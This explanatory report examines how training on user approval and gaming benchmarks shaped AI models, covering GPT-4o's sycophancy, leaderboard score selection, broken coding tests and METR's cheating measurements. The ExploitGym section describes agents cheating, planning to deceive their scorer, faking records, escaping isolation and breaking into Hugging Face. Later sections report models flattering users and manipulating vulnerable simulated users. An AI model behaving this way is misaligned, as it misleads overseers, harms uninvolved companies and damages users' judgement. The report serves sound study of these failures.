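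OpenAI also had reason to expect sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A bad score on such a test would have given the Model Behavior team a stronger argument than its own impression of the model.

OpenAI had also seen how attached people could become to a chatbot. In 2020 its language model powered Replika, an app that lets people create AI companions. Many users fell in love with theirs, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled that when the app began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Some OpenAI employees thought it too risky to keep supplying Replika, while others argued that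 adults should be free to decide. The companies eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

A companion app sells attachment, so users' approval and return visits measure its product fairly directly. Meta had a similar aim for its AI characters, but Nie and colleagues chose not to use thumbs-up data directly in reinforcement learning. On this point Meta was more cautious than OpenAI, which says it does not try to hold people's attention. However, the Meta paper appeared in 2026, so the team may have learned from OpenAI's mistake.

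### What approval can tell a company

OpenAI has a reasonable case for caring whether people like its product. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came to do. It says OpenAI also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Turley told Heath that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise the time people spent, since ChatGPT was free and people subscribed if they liked it.

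Approval data give a company information it could hardly get elsewhere. A user knows whether the recipe worked or the letter sounded like her, and an expert grader does not. Users may have liked GPT-4o partly for clearer explanations or a kinder tone, which a physics test would not detect. Its mediocre gains in science and reasoning therefore don't prove that users were responding only to flattery.

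Much depends on when the company measures user approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In March 2026 an interviewer asked Turley to divide 100 points among the numbers he watched. He gave them all to long-term retention, and said the sign of lasting value was whether people came back in three months. By then, the woman with the parking fine might have received the larger fine, and if she blamed ChatGPT she might not come back.

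Three-month retention is a better signal than a thumbs-up for mistakes that users eventually discover. It works less well when users never connect the resulting loss to the chatbot or when somebody else bears it. It also counts a person who can't stop using ChatGPT as a success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use, so the finding does not show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it makes frequent use a doubtful measure of benefit.

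### A safer model and a growth target

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users hated the new model and complained that it was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Over the following week OpenAI reversed many of its launch decisions, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, and made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

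Turley's explanation suggests that OpenAI does not simply follow its engagement figures. He told Heath that ChatGPT was still growing after the launch and that the data might not show how its most devoted users felt. The company restored GPT-4o despite the cost of running an old model. Turley said that decisions driven by short-term metrics usually ruin a product. He also described a person calling ChatGPT their only friend as a side effect that OpenAI had not wanted to build and took seriously.

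These protests don't necessarily contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not enjoy extra sycophancy, since many protesters had used GPT-4o for months rather than for a single chat. Some may also have wanted warmth or help with fiction, which a model can provide without agreeing with everything they say.

In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily active users by the end of the year. The Journal report that Low reposted also describes an October code orange about growth. OpenAI had declared another code orange in the spring to deal with sycophancy.

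OpenAI could meet a target for daily users without flattery, through better search or a faster app. In the same month, the company said it had cut the rate of responses that did not fully follow its guidance on mental health by 65 percent. The remark about the safer version is more worrying, because it links the company's growth problem to a change it had made partly to protect users. The public knows of that remark only through the four employees.

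On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" after Google released a strong new model. The Journal reported that he told them to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He also said OpenAI should top rankings like LM Arena's. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, cited a report by The Information that the company would also delay its advertising plans. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through its own unnamed sources. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said on the record in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that such declarations were a way to focus staff on one topic.

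Seven months after the post-mortem, OpenAI's chief executive was asking the company to make more use of the kind of data that had helped cause the April failure. He may have meant using it with better safeguards. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing, which let it make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. OpenAI also said it had adjusted its training so that feedback would not have too much influence, but it did not publish the new weighting.

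The pressure continued after the code red. ChatGPT missed OpenAI's target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Subscriber losses also remained a problem.

### The end of GPT-4o and the start of advertising

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The 15 days' notice narrowly kept Turley's promise of advance warning. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions of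 users. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1 percent was a share of all users, it understated the model's popularity among those who could choose it.

Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, the host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Some people tried to build their own versions using OpenAI's service for developers, where the model remained available.

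However, OpenAI had already adopted part of what the protesters wanted. It said their feedback had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users select a "Friendly" style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. The company also planned to reduce overly cautious or preachy responses. Unlike a single default, these settings let someone who wants blunt criticism avoid the tone that other people preferred. But people who are easily flattered may be more likely to turn up the warmth.

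OpenAI also introduced advertising in February 2026, the month it retired GPT-4o. In August 2025 Turley had not ruled out advertising, but he was wary of it because, he said, people valued getting the best answer with no other stakeholder in the middle. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and helping to pay for the free service.

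By 21 October, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100,000 advertisers had used its ad system, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI counted 89 countries with advertising. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gave 83, but it also gave a September total of 63, which with the 26 new countries makes 89. OpenAI has since appointed an exclusive reseller for advertisers based in 44 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads increases its market presence in 44 countries*.

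Advertising weakens Turley's argument about incentives. When subscriptions were the only way to make money from ordinary users, an extra hour of conversation with someone who would never subscribe only cost OpenAI money, but now that hour can bring in revenue. People who use ChatGPT more can see more ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* explains that advertisers can see how many people saw an ad and how often. The incentive is still small, because a billion dollars a year from more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each, much less than a subscription. Advertising has made a model that keeps people talking more valuable to OpenAI than it was in 2025, but this does not show that the company has changed how it trains its models.

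### Which promises outsiders can check

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to change how it trains, tests and announces its models. Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others.

| What OpenAI promised in spring 2025 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Offer several default personalities | Yes. ChatGPT has offered a choice since August 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Partly. Anyone can read the announcements, but a change that OpenAI leaves out is hard to spot |
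| Include sycophancy tests in the release process | Partly. Published scores would prove that a test exists, but not what score would stop a launch |
| Sometimes add an early trial for volunteers | Partly. The volunteers would know about it |
| Block a launch over bad behaviour, even when user trials look good | No, unless OpenAI reveals that it blocked one |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction | No. OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback, but outsiders cannot see the weights |

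The last two promises in the table are the most relevant to what went wrong in April. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts, but the company trusted the user data more, and another test might not have changed that decision.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by testing the models themselves. A team could give every new version the same hundred bad business plans and count how many it praises, without knowing what happened in OpenAI's launch meetings. This would catch a model that is sycophantic by default, but it could miss problems that appear only after months of stored memories. It also couldn't show whether the company knew about a fault before release. Internal records might show that, and in June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, advertising and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

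## Benchmarks, leaderboards and automatic graders

People who can't see how a company trains its models can still look up the models' scores. Public benchmarks and leaderboards help buyers compare models they have no time to test, and developers advertise good results when they release a model. Investors pay attention too. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the scores on a single leaderboard, LM Arena, which Altman told his staff to top. A high rank probably also helps with hiring, since researchers like to work on leading models.

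A misleading score does the developer little harm unless someone exposes it. Buyers who trust the score may pay for a model that is worse than the one ranked below it, and a rival that reported its results honestly loses the sale. When the score comes from automatic tests of code, programmers have to deal with any faults the tests missed.

### Publishing the best of several scores

On Chatbot Arena, LM Arena's main leaderboard, visitors vote between two unnamed models. The operator turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64 percent of their contests.

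Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of two million contests and 243 models. They found that some companies anonymously entered many unreleased variants of a model and could then publish only the best score. In early 2025 they counted 27 variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus 16 more from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from universities.

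This practice raises a company's score even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose each variant deserves a score of 1200, but the site has collected only enough votes to measure it with a typical error of 10 points, roughly the uncertainty in Singh and colleagues' tests. A company that enters one variant will get 1200 on average. A company that enters several and publishes the highest score will usually publish one that is too high by chance. The last column of the table shows what happens if the site then collects three times as many new votes on the published variant and averages them with the old ones.

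| Equal variants tested | Average published score | Average after new votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1201 |
| 10 | 1215 | 1204 |
| 27 | 1220 | 1205 |

A model with a 20-point lead wins only about 53 percent of contests, so a buyer who is fooled by the lead doesn't lose much. A rival can lose more because many models have similar scores. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names, it scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Two variants of a larger model that had both looked good enough to release scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

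The operator, now called Arena, disputes much of the paper. It objects that the two scores for the same model had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

Arena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two estimates from simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20, which can't both be right for the same set-up. Arena replied that the result depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the simulated scores. Arena estimates an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The invented example above is closer to Arena's figure.

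Arena promised that, for developers who had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. This is a reasonable remedy for lucky scores, but the new votes arrive after the launch, when many buyers and journalists have already seen the score. It also does nothing about the data that companies gain by entering more models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) shared less than a third.

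The researchers tested the value of Arena data by training versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. As they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge, so the result doesn't translate directly into leaderboard places. It is still decent evidence that a developer can train a model to suit this kind of contest without making it much better at anything else.

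The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says any developer may test as many variants as Arena's system can handle, and that it helped Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, test nine unreleased models in 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, and they began the study after noticing that one of the company's models appeared less often than rival models. They disclose this and say Cohere entered private variants only for their experiments. Even if Arena never favoured anyone, its policy helps companies that can afford to build dozens of variants.

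### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta tested its 27 variants shortly before it released the Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. The version of Maverick that the public could download was not the one that had earned this score.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers in them were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, when LM Arena scored it.

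Meta said it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name on the site. But a software company choosing a model from the announcement could easily have missed the label. It could have downloaded Maverick for free, spent weeks building a product around it and only then discovered that the score belonged to another model.

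Lucky scores cannot explain the whole gap between the two versions. Meta had tuned one of them to win votes, much as OpenAI used its own users' choices to train GPT-4o.

### Tests that grade code

Automatic tests of code ought to be harder to game than human ratings, because emoticons don't affect whether code works. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most widely used of these tests, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code without seeing the tests. It passes if its change fixes the problem and leaves the rest of the software working. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier benchmark.

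OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4 percent of the problems still had serious faults. Some tests accepted only a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

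These faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the full benchmark. A competent programmer who knew nothing about the tests would therefore struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

However, the models had some information about the tests. The original fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a setting that the tests required but the description didn't mention. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three reproduced details of some problems or fixes.

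Benchmark answers in the training data can raise a model's score even if the developer did not intend it. This also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because one that removes the answers will look worse than a rival that leaves them in.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation less than six months later. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that a review using AI agents judged 27.4 percent of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. The company's final estimate was about 30 percent.

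If 30 percent of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent of all tasks must have passed broken ones amounting to at least 10 percent of the total. Some of those passes may come from tests that were too lenient. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, this was the problem the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1 percent in the AI review. Models may also have guessed or remembered what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

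Tests that are too strict make good models look bad, and tests that are too lenient leave programmers to fix the faulty code that passes. Suppose a shop asks an AI system to correct the refunds on discounted orders, and the only test uses an order with a 10 percent discount. The system writes a fix that works only for that discount. It passes, and the shop starts using the code. Weeks later, a programmer who has never seen the code has to work out why customers with 20 percent discounts are getting the wrong refunds. If the AI developer trained the model with tests like this one, the training also rewarded the model for fixes like this.

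OpenAI's audits show that a popular benchmark accepted incomplete fixes. They don't show how often such code reaches real products, where other programmers may catch the faults before release. OpenAI also competes on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people regard them. However, it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and the second audit undermined OpenAI's own advice.

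### How to count cheating

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task prohibits. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

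| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

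The most useful estimate depends on who is using it. A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because it would have to redo the work. Someone worried about dangerous abilities has reason to think 11.3 hours is too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

METR concluded that Sol's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. Because the test results were so uncertain, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluation of OpenAI's model therefore depended partly on OpenAI's own figures. METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

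METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol cheated, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behaviour. METR said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to cheat less, because training could have taught that model to avoid detection.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents gaming a benchmark harmed a company that was not involved in the test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which measures whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

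OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

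#### What the agents were looking for

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a secret string as proof that its attack worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a cheat that worked for every task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject a string obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

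OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If the agents had submitted the strings, the company would have got a falsely high score and the agents would probably have left Hugging Face alone. Instead, they searched Hugging Face for information about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that finding this information was a stronger motive for the attack than stealing answers. At least 20 percent of the agents they studied showed interest in tampering with their own records, and about 7 percent had faked small parts of them. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people.

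OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on answers, saying that the agents were looking for solutions online. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the agents did search for material related to their tasks before the attack. The independent account is more convincing on the motive for the attack because it traces how the plan developed in the agents' messages. However, the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI systems to read it, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

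#### OpenAI's testing choices

OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. This was sensible because the company wanted to know the most its models could do, and testing a model that refuses to try reveals little about that. In a later experiment, using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Ordinary customers therefore faced a much smaller risk than the test suggests, but without the safeguards, the company needed a very secure test environment.

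Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that correctly reported a task as impossible would have scored no better than one that did nothing. OpenAI also let some agents work on a problem for much longer than its commercial products allow, and those with more time were more likely to join the message board.

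An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent carried out most of the attack. The model wasn't being trained during the evaluation, but its earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found the hidden original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

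OpenAI had several chances to stop. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company took that service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

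OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts more weight on the warnings the company failed to act on. Even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could see that agents were repeatedly getting past the restrictions.

#### Who paid for the test

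The agents gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, took login credentials, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. Hugging Face had to replace the stolen credentials and shut out an intruder it could not identify. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that it also brought in outside forensic specialists.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face already had.

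The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it in the attack. They stored material in someone's account on another service that OpenAI does not name, and copied a private file from a Hugging Face user. JFrog, whose software OpenAI had used in its test environment, had to fix flaws that the agents found, although its other customers may be safer as a result.

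OpenAI says none of its own customers' data were affected. It bore some of the cost, because it had to rebuild systems, hire outside advisers and stop all training of the research model. California's lawsuit over the incident could add to that cost.

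## Costs to users and the people around them

A person who gets bad advice from a flattering chatbot may never notice anything wrong, and may even give the answer a thumbs-up, whereas Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and could hire forensic specialists to trace it. Researchers have had to measure the harm from flattery by giving some people flattering answers and others critical ones, then comparing the results.

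### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 chat models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The researchers used 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

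On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time. The models' reported rate was "48% higher", but the paper's chart shows differences from the human rate, so this appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, for a total of about 87 percent. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts.

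These rates include only answers that clearly endorsed or criticised the action, and most answers did neither. A typical model took a clear position on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it endorsed roughly one in ten of the full set, which is still a lot for actions such as forging signatures.

In a letter to *Science* about the study, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University called sycophancy "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals" (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026). The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, concedes that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The researchers had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the conflict. Friends might be more supportive, or they might be franker because they have to live with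 the consequences.

#### What flattery did to the participants

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial products do.

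The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording (804 people) | Imagined conflict, with reply labelled human or AI (801 people) | Own conflict, in a live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
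| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on people's judgement were smaller when they discussed their own conflicts, but one conversation still made them about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. They were also 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. A company choosing between the two chatbots by users' ratings would have picked the one that left people less willing to repair the conflict.

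Neither neutral wording nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgement. Participants could not reliably tell when a chatbot was being too agreeable, according to Stanford (2026), the researchers' university. One reason is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to deceive a girlfriend, a model credited the user with "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

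The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the figures show only the difference between the effects of an approving chatbot and a critical one. Some of that difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval.

Nobody knows who was in the wrong in the real conflicts. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor disputes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, but the participants had no relationship to lose. The two kinds of experiment are more convincing together than either would be alone.

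The main measures also capture intentions rather than actions. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50 percent after sycophantic advice. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Lee, one of the researchers, warns that the effects could matter even more for children and teenagers. That is plausible, but the participants' average age was 38.

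These results seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot less. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared that chatbot with an ordinary one that already favoured the user's side, while Cheng and colleagues compared an ordinary level of sycophancy with open criticism. People may like roughly the amount of flattery that commercial products already offer, and dislike both more and less. If so, market pressure would prevent the most absurd flattery but preserve the kind that left somebody without an apology.

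The person who would have received that apology did not rate the chatbot, and the sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention that person's point of view. Even in an ordinary quarrel, then, sycophancy can also harm someone whose opinion never enters the training data.

### How training can mislead people

Two experiments from 2024 tested whether training on approval could produce this kind of behaviour without anyone intending it. The results of one have held up better than those of the other.

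#### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, then had people check 250 items of each kind. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Correct judgements earned higher pay.

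For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because the students usually checked code with a few simple tests of their own. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
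|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval of the answers rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the answers barely became more accurate. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the stories, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

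However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the code. The program cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. If a model cannot find the right answer and its grader cannot recognise it, the model can improve its score only by sounding more convincing.

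They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, a newer chat model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer chat model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The shortened stories therefore explain much of the difference in accuracy, but they can't fully explain the original result.

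Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they tried only one of the three set-ups. The original evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because no sensible developer would train a model on questions it couldn't answer. The programming result is more realistic, because programmers sometimes have to rely on easy tests. However, the training also cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions.

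The critics accept that training on people's feedback creates an incentive to mislead them, and say commercial products trained on users' ratings have already done so. They consider feedback from paid annotators a different case.

#### Finding the users who respond to manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), by Williams and colleagues, examines that more dangerous case. The researchers had AI models play users who held conversations and rated them, then trained small chat models on the ratings in settings such as therapy, booking travel and advice about harmful habits. The chat models learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and to encourage harmful behaviour when the simulated user would reward it.

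In one version, only 2 percent of the simulated users would respond well to manipulation. The model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. In a therapy conversation, it encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

The researchers chose the 2 percent figure rather than estimating how many real people are vulnerable, and simulated users may be easier to read than real ones. The experiment still shows why good average behaviour offers little reassurance, since a tester who spoke to 50 of these users at random would have about a one-in-three chance of meeting none of the vulnerable ones. The researchers also used another AI model to remove harmful answers from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the chat model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

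Later experience with real users supports part of this result. The heart-emoji experiment at Meta and the GPT-4o update both showed that training on users' reactions can produce behaviour the company doesn't want, but neither showed a model learning to single out vulnerable people.

### From preference data to personal profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy in people's choices between answers, the instructions given to AI graders, and the information a chatbot has about its user. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt.

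The analysis began with three public collections of people's choices between answers. An AI grader placed each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
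|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors asking their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The researchers conclude that the data do not support the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. Much of the preference for agreement concerned true claims. That is a fair reading of the first and third datasets, but Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly preferred agreement when a moral or personal claim was invalid. Their situation is also the closest to that of ChatGPT users choosing between two answers to their own questions. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had used such choices, which are separate from the thumbs ratings it added in the April update.

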